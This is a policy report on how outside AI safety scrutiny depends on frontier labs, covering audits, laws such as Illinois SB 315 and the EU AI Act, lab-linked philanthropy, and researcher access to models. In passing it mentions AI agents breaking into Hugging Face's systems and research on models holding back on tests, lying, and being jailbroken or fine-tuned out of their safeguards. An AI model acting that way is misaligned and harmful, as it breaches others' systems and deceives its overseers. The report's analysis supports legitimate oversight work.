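The government then asked the labs to hire auditors. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*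 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

At first the Accord had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges were still voluntary, and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

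Two people in the auditing business thought the Accord left too much unspecified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market needs rules, because otherwise careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Both men's firms could profit from rules that favour established auditors, but their concern is reasonable because a lab that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

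### Laws that create a duty

The table below compares the voluntary arrangements with laws and one Californian bill.

| Arrangement | Who picks the tester or auditor | Who pays | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by AISI and CAISI | The government | The government | No legal penalty |
| White House Accord | The company | The company | No legal penalty |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The company | The company | It breaks state law |
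| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | The company, from bodies the state approves | Presumably the company | It goes without a defence in some lawsuits |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | The European Commission | Presumably the Commission | Fines and possible limits on sale |

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. These labs will no longer be able to refuse an audit, but they will still choose and pay the auditor.

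MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Brundage runs AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing and supported the Illinois bill. Under his rule, a lab would still pay for its audit, but someone else, perhaps a public agency, would have to assign the auditor. This would remove the lab's most obvious way to reward a favourable report.

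The Illinois audits are also narrow. According to Transformer, they check whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is adequate. A lab could therefore pass by keeping very weak commitments.

A federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in draft in June 2026 would partly address both problems. Each frontier developer would have to retain an auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would assess whether the company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate and whether the company followed them. A Trahan aide told Transformer that the final version would require companies to do what the auditor considered necessary. The draft would also raise CAISI's budget tenfold, to $100 million a year.

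In return, the bill would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. If the block covered SB 315, it could override the Illinois audits before they had produced much. Many AI safety groups opposed the bill, but Anton Leicht thought the trade was worthwhile because it would start building the federal institutions that AI governance needs. Hashim doubted that the bill would pass, because House Democrats had signalled strong opposition and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

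California's legislature has considered less forceful ways to use outside auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but developers that obtained it would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. The register could help customers avoid bad auditors, but it would not require labs to hire auditors or give them access.

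The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to check whether a company complies when its documents don't settle the question, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict sales of the model or have it withdrawn.

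Labs have no say in choosing these experts, and the experts have no reason to worry about being rehired by them. The Commission also has a 60-member scientific panel to support enforcement, which includes Bengio and Brundage. The companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, have promised to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

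But a lab does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. If these powers had been in force in April 2026, the Commission could have demanded access to GPT-5.5's final safeguards and fined OpenAI if it refused, although the evaluation might well have come after the launch.

### How much a government still depends on the labs

A legal right to access a model is of little use to a government with nobody able to test it. Hatheway wrote that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Governments therefore recruit from the labs or turn to nonprofits, many of which need the labs' cooperation for their other work. Founders Pledge warned that without enough capacity to test for the right risks, legal mandates would produce only "the appearance of safety".

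Governments also have reasons to stay on good terms with the labs. In July 2025, the month AISI launched the Alignment Project, Britain signed an agreement with OpenAI that included help with using AI in public services, as Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported. In the United States, ten Trump administration officials may have held up to $43.8 million in SpaceX or xAI shares before SpaceX went public, according to Transformer. Senior officials had also reportedly discussed having the government buy stakes in major AI companies, which would make it indirectly dependent on the labs.

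Political support can disappear even if no lab withdraws anything. CAISI hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. It also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By then the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

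ABC News reported in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared the administration might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others hoped the move would bring the centre more prominence and money. There is no public evidence that a lab caused the turmoil, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. Even so, CAISI's findings about particular models remain unpublished.

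AISI looks more secure because it has a planned budget until 2029/30. But Founders Pledge thought political support for it had weakened, and gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, partly for polling and press work to defend the country's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge was explaining its own grant and so had reason to stress the danger, but ministers can revise a spending plan far more easily than Parliament can repeal a law.

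A company can't withdraw a power that a statute gives to a regulator. This matters in a case like GPT-5.5, where the company could release its model before the tester had finished. A lab that dislikes Article 92 has to persuade European lawmakers to change it, and in the meantime it must grant access or risk a fine. Lawmakers can weaken a statute, but only through a public process, whereas a lab can let a private testing agreement lapse without explaining why.

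Labs try to influence the law. According to Transformer, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million. Labs sometimes support government scrutiny. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI be required to evaluate the most capable models but have no power to approve or block their release, which would remain the developer's decision.

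## Money that comes from the labs: grants, foundations and donated shares

Labs, their founders and their staff also donate money, some of which goes to people who study the dangers of AI. These gifts range from research grants made directly by a company to grants from a foundation that bought shares in a lab years ago and now spends the gains. The indirect sources are potentially far larger. Two corporate grant schemes that started in 2023 were worth about $10 million each, while the shares that Anthropic, its founders and its employees had set aside or promised for charity were worth nearly $250 billion at the price of the company's stock-market listing in November 2026. Very little of that $250 billion could have reached a safety group by December.

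### Research grants from companies

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It started with just over $10 million, some of it from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The fund's main purpose was to pay outside researchers to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. A nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, with advice from a committee that included company and independent experts. The companies therefore had some say in what the fund supported, but no single lab could choose the recipients on its own.

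OpenAI's grant scheme shows how quickly a company's priorities can change. In December 2023, OpenAI and Schmidt offered $10 million in "fast grants" for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. University labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on the same problem, ran the scheme. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. Recipients could keep their grants, but the people inside OpenAI most likely to argue for a second round had left.

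The two schemes together came to about an eighth of what Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2024. Anthropic's corporate giving in 2026 was much larger but mostly went to other causes. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco.

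The jobs money is the closest of these to safety research, since Anthropic is paying people to study harm that its own products might do. One critic told Fortune (2026) that governments should research AI's benefits and harms themselves instead of leaving it to the companies.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept about 26% of the company, a stake OpenAI then valued at about $130 billion. At the $850 billion valuation OpenAI reached in early 2026, 26% would be worth about $220 billion, though new investors may have diluted the stake.

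The Foundation said it would start by committing $25 billion to two areas: health, and what it called AI resilience, meaning defences against harm that AI might do. It gave no deadline and no split between the two. If a tenth went to AI safety, that would be $2.5 billion, more than twice what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. But recipients can't spend the money until the Foundation awards it as grants. For comparison, OpenAI gave £5.6 million to Britain's Alignment Project.

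The Foundation is an unusual funder because it controls the company that its wealth comes from. It appoints OpenAI's directors, and most of its board members also sat on the company's board after the restructuring. Fortune (2026) quotes an observer, Fried, who noted that state attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and security, and that the Foundation can veto company decisions on those issues. Fried was more worried that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the October 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to list its shares at a reasonable price.

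A safety group with a grant from the OpenAI Foundation would be taking money from OpenAI's controlling owner. If the group's research persuaded the Foundation to block a profitable model, the Foundation would reduce the value of its own endowment, nearly all of which is in OpenAI. It might still act on the research, but few other funders would lose so much by acting on a grantee's findings.

### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledge

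In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that all seven co-founders would give away 80% of their wealth. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* that Amodei presented the pledge mainly as a response to extreme inequality. Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion at the time, making the pledge worth about $21 billion in total.

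By November the Anthropic founders' giving pledge was worth more than five times as much. The founders held roughly 1.69 billion shares (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), and Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, which makes 80% of their holding worth $112 billion. The company's filing for the listing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom.

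Anthropic's founders could give away most of their shares without losing much power over the lab. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Sataua reports that founders can stay in the founders' company as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary voting shares they held at the listing. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

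Anthropic also created a Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and put 846.8 million shares into it, 5% of the company. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so its money would be a direct tie to the lab, much like a corporate grant. Sataua says the fund could support nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers affected by AI. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Neither the founders nor the fund had promised the AI safety field a share of the money.

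The table values each pool at the $83 listing price. The figures for employees are based on an estimate by TechCrunch, which Canelakes reports.

| Pool of Anthropic shares | Value at $83 a share | Who decides where it goes | Earliest likely date for large gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Each founder | Spring 2027 for some shares, autumn 2027 for the rest |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic | No timetable |
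| Company match on employees' gifts | about $46 billion | The employees who gave | Spring 2027 |
| Employees' own pledges | about $20 billion | The employees who gave | Spring 2027 |

These values can change within days. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* that they were below $83 by the following Tuesday and lost another 8% on Wednesday. They had fallen at least 31% from the opening trade in less than a week, so a charity that had budgeted on the first day's price would already have had to revise its plans.

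### How an employee's shares reach a safety group

Lab employees are probably the most likely source of new money for the safety field, because they choose the causes themselves and many already know the field well. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

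An employee can give shares through a donor-advised fund. The employee transfers the shares to the organisation that runs the fund, called the sponsor, and can't take them back. The sponsor sells them when the rules allow, and the employee then recommends which charities should receive the money. The sponsor normally follows the recommendation but has the final say. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) names Daffy as one of the sponsors that Anthropic works with.

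Giving shares is cheaper for the donor than selling them and giving the cash. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* explains that the donor can deduct the shares' full market value from taxable income and avoids tax on the gain. For someone who received shares when Anthropic was worth a few billion dollars, nearly all of their value may be gain.

Anthropic then adds three of its own shares for each share a longer-serving employee donates, and one for each share newer staff donate. Suppose an early employee donates 1,000 shares at $83. The gift is worth $83,000, and Anthropic's 3,000 shares raise the total to $332,000. If the price falls to $60 before the sponsor sells, the account will hold $240,000. The matching shares are Class N shares, which carry no voting rights but generally become ordinary shares when the holder sells them to an outsider.

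About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation-matching program. TechCrunch's figures, $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in matches at $95 a share, imply an average match of 2.3 to 1. On those figures, staff on the 3-to-1 rate account for roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock, so much of the money comes from early employees. The match comes at the expense of other shareholders, since each new share slightly reduces their percentage of the company. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had listed the match for prospective investors as a non-cash expense.

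By December 2026 the listing had released little of this money. Most holders had agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and many employees couldn't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until the following spring. Even then, donors can leave money in donor-advised funds for years, because the funds have no annual payout requirement.

Some money was available earlier, because in February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, and sellers could have given the proceeds to safety groups. It is hard to tell how much they gave, because a charity's accounts often list a grant from a donor-advised fund under the sponsor's name, as with the gift MATS received through Schwab Charitable. METR refuses gifts from frontier lab employees, so it presumably received none of this money.

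The founders also had some cash, having filed to sell $1.96 billion of shares around the listing, about 1.4% of their holding at $83 a share. The US Treasury Secretary said at least one of them planned to donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. This was the first gift by a founder to become public after the listing, and it was unrelated to safety research.

### Philanthropists who invested in Anthropic

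Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's AI safety grants, has had ties to two labs. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) lists a $30 million gift in 2017 to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. He later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more commercial, and invested early in Anthropic. He was also a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board.

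In 2025 Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give together, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. Fortune put the stake at $500 million. A spokesperson told the New York Times that they did this to avoid profiting personally. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article in which Moskovitz says the couple invested to promote safety. Moskovitz remained uneasy about Anthropic's success, and the article describes social media posts in which he worried that AI was advancing too fast for society to control.

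The transfer dealt with a personal conflict of interest, but the couple's charitable budget still rises and falls with Anthropic's share price because the nonprofit now owns the shares and plans to reinvest the returns.

When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures, also took part. Four of the field's larger funders in 2025, Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic Ventures, therefore either invested in that round or have a backer who did. Some of these investors may have sold their shares since. Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind, before Google bought it in 2014.

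Foundations with no roots in effective altruism have also bought lab shares. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had owned a large stake in Anthropic, and its administrators sold most of it in 2024 to repay creditors. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reported that the Ford Foundation bought $5 million of these shares, the Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. They hoped for some influence over how AI develops, but together they bought less than 1% of the shares in an $884 million sale. These foundations too will have more to spend if Anthropic's share price rises.

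### What a crash would cost a grantee

Redwood Research was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient. The grant may be part of the $70 million over two years that Coefficient has described, since it is about half that amount. Stan (2026) used the case in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* to argue that independent scrutiny of frontier AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else.

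Stan's argument relied on a forecast by Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had made a similar estimate in May, of at least $37 billion. Only Anthropic had gone public by early December. If 1% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, more than Coefficient committed to the field in 2025.

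How exposed is a single organisation? If a funder spends a fixed share of its assets each year, a simple formula gives the approximate answer:

loss of income ≈ s × h × d

Here s is the share of the grantee's income that comes from the funder, h is the share of the funder's assets in the lab, and d is the fall in the lab's value. For example, a grantee might get 96% of its income from one funder, as MATS did from Coefficient and Good Ventures in 2025. If half of the funder's assets are in one lab and the lab loses 80% of its value, the funder's assets fall by 40%. If the funder's grants fall in proportion, the grantee loses 0.96 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 38% of its income. This is an illustration, not an estimate of what would happen to MATS.

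| Income from the funder | Funder's assets in the lab | Fall in the lab's value | Loss of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 50% | 80% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 96% | 20% | 80% | 15% |
| 96% | 50% | 30% | 14% |

The 50% assumption is probably too high for Moskovitz and Tuna. If Fortune's $500 million figure was based on Anthropic's late-2025 valuation of $183 billion, the stake would have been worth about $4 billion at the listing, before any dilution. *Good Ventures Foundation*, ProPublica's summary of the foundation's tax filings, lists assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024. On those figures, about a third of the couple's charitable money would be in Anthropic. Including Moskovitz's personal fortune, which Transformer implies was about $10 billion, would bring the share below a fifth. Using these proportions instead of 50% reduces the loss in the first row to between 14% and 26%.

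On the other hand, an AI crash that hurt Anthropic would probably also lower the value of any Meta shares the couple still hold. Moskovitz's wealth came originally from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is itself a frontier lab.

Having more donors doesn't always make an organisation safer. With several funders, the total loss is the sum of s × h × d for each of them. If Anthropic's value fell by 80%, an organisation with four equal funders, each with half its assets in Anthropic, would lose 40% of its funding, the same as with one such funder. Having four funders would still protect it better against one of them changing its mind. This is why it matters that so many of the field's large donors invested in the same company.

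In practice, the share of their assets that funders spend varies. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets a year, but they can give more. Good Ventures' filings show how much its payout rate has varied.

| Year to June | Assets at year end | Charitable spending | Spending as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.38 billion | $168 million | 3.8% |
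| 2022 | $4.00 billion | $344 million | 8.6% |
| 2023 | $5.86 billion | $338 million | 5.8% |
| 2024 | $7.94 billion | $377 million | 4.8% |

In the year to June 2022, the foundation's assets fell by 9% but its spending doubled. A committed funder can therefore protect its grantees from a bad year, but that protection would be much harder to sustain after a lasting 40% fall in assets.

Expectations of new donations can also make the damage worse than the formula suggests. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion because it expected much more money for such work in future. Berger said Coefficient might grow a lot, partly in response to these trends. This makes sense if the new donors arrive. But if the lab shares collapse first, the older funders will have spent more of their reserves, and the organisations they enlarged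 will need more money.

In 2022 many nonprofits in the field hired staff or made plans because they had been promised grants from the FTX Future Fund. FTX then collapsed, and some recipients had to return money they had already received. Jeff Kaufman, who leads a team at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares wouldn't be subject to the same clawbacks, even if the whole AI industry failed. But a group that hires people in the hope of a future gift could still have to let them go if the gift doesn't arrive.

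A crash could also leave a lab with less money, and the lab might then cut its safety team, research grants and free access to its models at the same time as philanthropists cut their grants. It might also slow down its most ambitious projects, which would make some safety work less urgent, but the models already in use would still need testing.

### Whether donors would spare their employer

Critics also worry about what happens if the shares hold their value. They think donors who work for the same lab will favour the theories of safety that are popular there and avoid groups that want to stop its work. Transformer quotes a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who expected such donors to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer suggests that groups that run evaluations, do alignment research or propose practical rules would do well, but that PauseAI, which campaigns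 for a halt to frontier development, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) probably wouldn't.

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has made a similar charge about existing money. She accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund PauseAI US because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient may instead disagree with PauseAI's strategy. In his account of the funding gaps in early 2025, Todd listed several other kinds of work that Good Ventures had stopped supporting, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on the welfare of digital minds. Neither is an obvious threat to Anthropic, so the foundation evidently had other reasons for narrowing its giving. Elmore could still be right about PauseAI US, but the refusal alone is weak evidence for her explanation.

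Shared beliefs may matter more than deliberate protection. Many people at Anthropic and at the nonprofits that study it come from the same movement, read the same arguments and know one another. A donor could sincerely believe that the best safety work is work that labs can adopt without slowing down. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has argued for roughly this kind of work. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objected more broadly that the listing had given great wealth to people whose philosophy Shultz distrusts.

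Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommended reviews by outside bodies and required that the reviewers have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky also acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might carry out these reviews. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has criticised effective altruism, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky. But he was enthusiastic about employees using their money to improve their own industry, which they understand better than most donors do.

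The few thousand employees are unlikely to agree on everything. Many will give to global health or animal welfare, and some disagree with their employer about safety. But their choices may be less varied than their number suggests, because new donors with demanding jobs often want advice. Coefficient invites anyone who can give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, though Berger says, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role". If the employees mostly rely on Coefficient and Longview, however, two or three teams of advisers will choose much of what they fund.

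Employees who donate some of their shares in a lab usually keep others, so they still gain when the share price rises. If Anthropic's founders gave away 80% of their shares at the listing price, they would still own about $28 billion of the company between them, or $4 billion each, and would still have a strong financial interest in its success.

Tallinn's giving is better evidence that people with a stake in a lab can fund its critics. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, but he also provided the $1.6 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for MIRI, which wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligent AI. The fund deliberately gives weight to minority views, so his example doesn't show that thousands of busy employees will also fund critics.

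By March 2026, Anthropic's staff had also given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians who support AI safety laws, according to Transformer. These donations are weaker evidence than Tallinn's gift, because Anthropic itself favours some regulation and had given money to a group that backed two of the four. Donations in support of a law that Anthropic opposes would be a better test, because employees who want to support such a law are in a harder position.

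The most practical argument for taking the money is that refusing it would leave good work undone. METR can refuse it because other donors have committed large sums, but few organisations have that choice. For a small group whose plans don't appeal to Coefficient, a gift from a lab employee may be the only realistic way to start. The gift would make the group less dependent on the field's largest funder, but would also tie it to a lab.

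## Access to models and computing power for research

Most outside researchers use the same public models that paying customers use, sometimes with free credits from the lab. This access is enough for some safety studies but not for others.

### What each level of access allows

The most limited kind of access is the public service, where a researcher sends a prompt and reads the answer. Some labs also sell fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, though labs often hide it. Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works, are harder to access. Labs also keep versions they never release, such as snapshots from different points in training and "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests.

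The examples in this table draw mainly on *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026). The paper is about access for evaluators, but other researchers need the same kinds of access.

| Access | A study it makes possible | Who gets it from a closed lab | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Finding prompts that get past safeguards | Anyone, within the terms of service | Yes |
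| Fine-tuning | Checking whether extra training brings back harmful behaviour | Customers, for some models | Yes |
| Full written reasoning | Telling whether a model failed a test or held back | Some evaluators | Yes, if the model writes it |
| Activations | Looking for internal signs that a model is lying | Hardly any outsiders | Yes |
| Unreleased versions | Finding when in training a bad habit appeared | A few testing partners | Only if the developer publishes them |

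Researchers have found many flaws using only the access that labs sell. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* lists attacks that used persuasion or languages with little training data, and ways to remove a model's safeguards through the labs' own fine-tuning services. But outsiders often can't explain the behavior they see. If ChatGPT refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. OpenAI may also update the model during a study.

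Rare behaviour is especially hard to study from outside. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a researcher needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Log-probabilities make this much easier. They show how likely the model was to choose each word, so a researcher can calculate the chance of the whole answer without waiting for it to appear.

Labs have a reason to withhold these numbers, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most such risks, for example by letting outsiders run deeper analyses through an API while the weights stay on the lab's servers, though they accept that this would take staff time. A lab has some reason to spend that time on an evaluator who is testing its next release, but much less on a graduate student with a speculative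 idea.

Researchers also need access to old models. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) noted that labs often withdraw them after releasing new ones, although comparing successive models helps researchers predict the capabilities of future ones. Once a lab has retired a model, outside researchers cannot repeat experiments on it to check the results.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described the labs' APIs as too shallow and inflexible for many kinds of research. By mid-2026, deeper access was still mostly limited to evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. Anthropic reserved it for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", and OpenAI for trusted outside assessments. The institute found no deeper access for outside researchers at xAI.

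Researchers may also know less than they used to about the models they can use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. The 2025 edition changed many of the questions and added companies, which probably explains part of the fall, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, so a researcher who sees a model solve a dangerous problem often can't tell whether it worked out the answer or had seen it in training.

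### Credits and researcher schemes

Labs give free use of their models to many researchers, usually in small amounts.

| Scheme | Size of award | Who can get it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits | Researchers at institutions, and research nonprofits | Public models only, for 12 months |
| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | Usually $1,000 in credits | Researchers on safety topics that Anthropic considers a priority | Standard models |
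| Google's Gemini Academic Program | $100,000 to MATS in 2025 | Scientists and academic researchers | Credits for the Gemini API |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Three ChatGPT Plus subscriptions | Faculty and postdocs, mostly in science and engineering | Up to 12 months |

OpenAI wants its Researcher Access Program to help people with little money, especially those early in their careers. The program's topics include alignment, interpretability and misuse. But applicants need an active link to a research organisation, which excludes people working entirely on their own.

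OpenAI reviews applications to its Researcher Access Program only four times a year, and the credits take another four to six weeks to arrive, according to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Someone who applies just after the March review may therefore have to wait until July or August. Researchers who change universities can't take their credits with them, and OpenAI doesn't extend credits that expire.

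A thousand dollars pays for far fewer runs in research on agents, which may work on a single task for hours, than in a study that sends short prompts to a cheap model. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit software flaws for less than $50 a run. At $50 a run, $1,000 pays for 20 runs. If an agent succeeds in ten of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 385 runs and cost more than $19,000.

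The same index lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year for safety research and may give recipients access to the company's models. The listing relies on a third-party grants website, so the amounts and terms are uncertain. The institute found no dedicated grant scheme for outside safety research at Meta or xAI.

OpenAI's largest program by number of people has little to do with safety. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reported in July that the program would start with 10,000 users and was part of a $250 million initiative to support science. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, each approved researcher gets three subscriptions, two of them for collaborators. A chat subscription is useful for writing code or checking a proof, but poorly suited to running thousands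 of controlled tests on a model. Some safety researchers in computer science will qualify, but those in law or philosophy probably won't.

Labs can close or change these schemes at any time. OpenAI had stopped taking applications for its Researcher Access Program before announcing in February 2025 that they were open again after some updates. Anthropic chooses who receives credits under its separate AI for Science programme "in its sole discretion". Existing awards are safer, since OpenAI let earlier recipients of its academic subscriptions keep their terms when it changed the offer in November 2026.

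Governments can also cut off access to models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. Researchers who had planned to study the model would have lost access, even if they had Anthropic's support and unused credits.

### Free credits at MATS and METR

MATS lists the computing credits it receives separately from cash. Anthropic gave it API credits worth an estimated $35,000 in late 2024, and Google gave it $100,000 in credits in November 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI gave it $120,000 worth of access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding tool Codex. MATS also lists research grants from Thinking Machines, another AI company, but does not state their value.

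The credits Anthropic gave MATS in 2024 were worth less than 0.6% of the cash the programme received that year, and Google's in 2025 were worth about 0.5%. MATS could have bought the credits itself without much trouble, and getting them from a different lab each year made it less reliant on any one lab.

Losing access to OpenAI's models would harm MATS much more than losing $120,000, because the access would be harder to replace. If OpenAI closed the accounts of MATS and its researchers, they could not study its closed models, even with a grant from Coefficient Giving. They could still study another lab's models, but they would have to end any project on how ChatGPT in particular responds to manipulation.

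OpenAI's gift also shows that safety researchers use the labs' models as tools. A researcher may study an open-weight model and still rely on Codex to write the experiment's code. This reliance is easier to end because several companies sell coding tools, though switching would take time and the alternative might be worse.

METR's free use of models is harder to measure because METR doesn't put a value on it. METR takes no money from AI companies but acknowledges receiving "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the pieces of text by which labs measure and charge for use. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens.

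METR tests agents on long tasks, which can use far more tokens than a conversation, so its free tokens could be worth much more than the credits MATS lists. However, "significant" could mean anything from a useful saving to a large part of METR's running costs. With $71 million in recent commitments, METR could probably pay a substantial bill. An annual estimate like the one MATS publishes would show whether it could do so comfortably.

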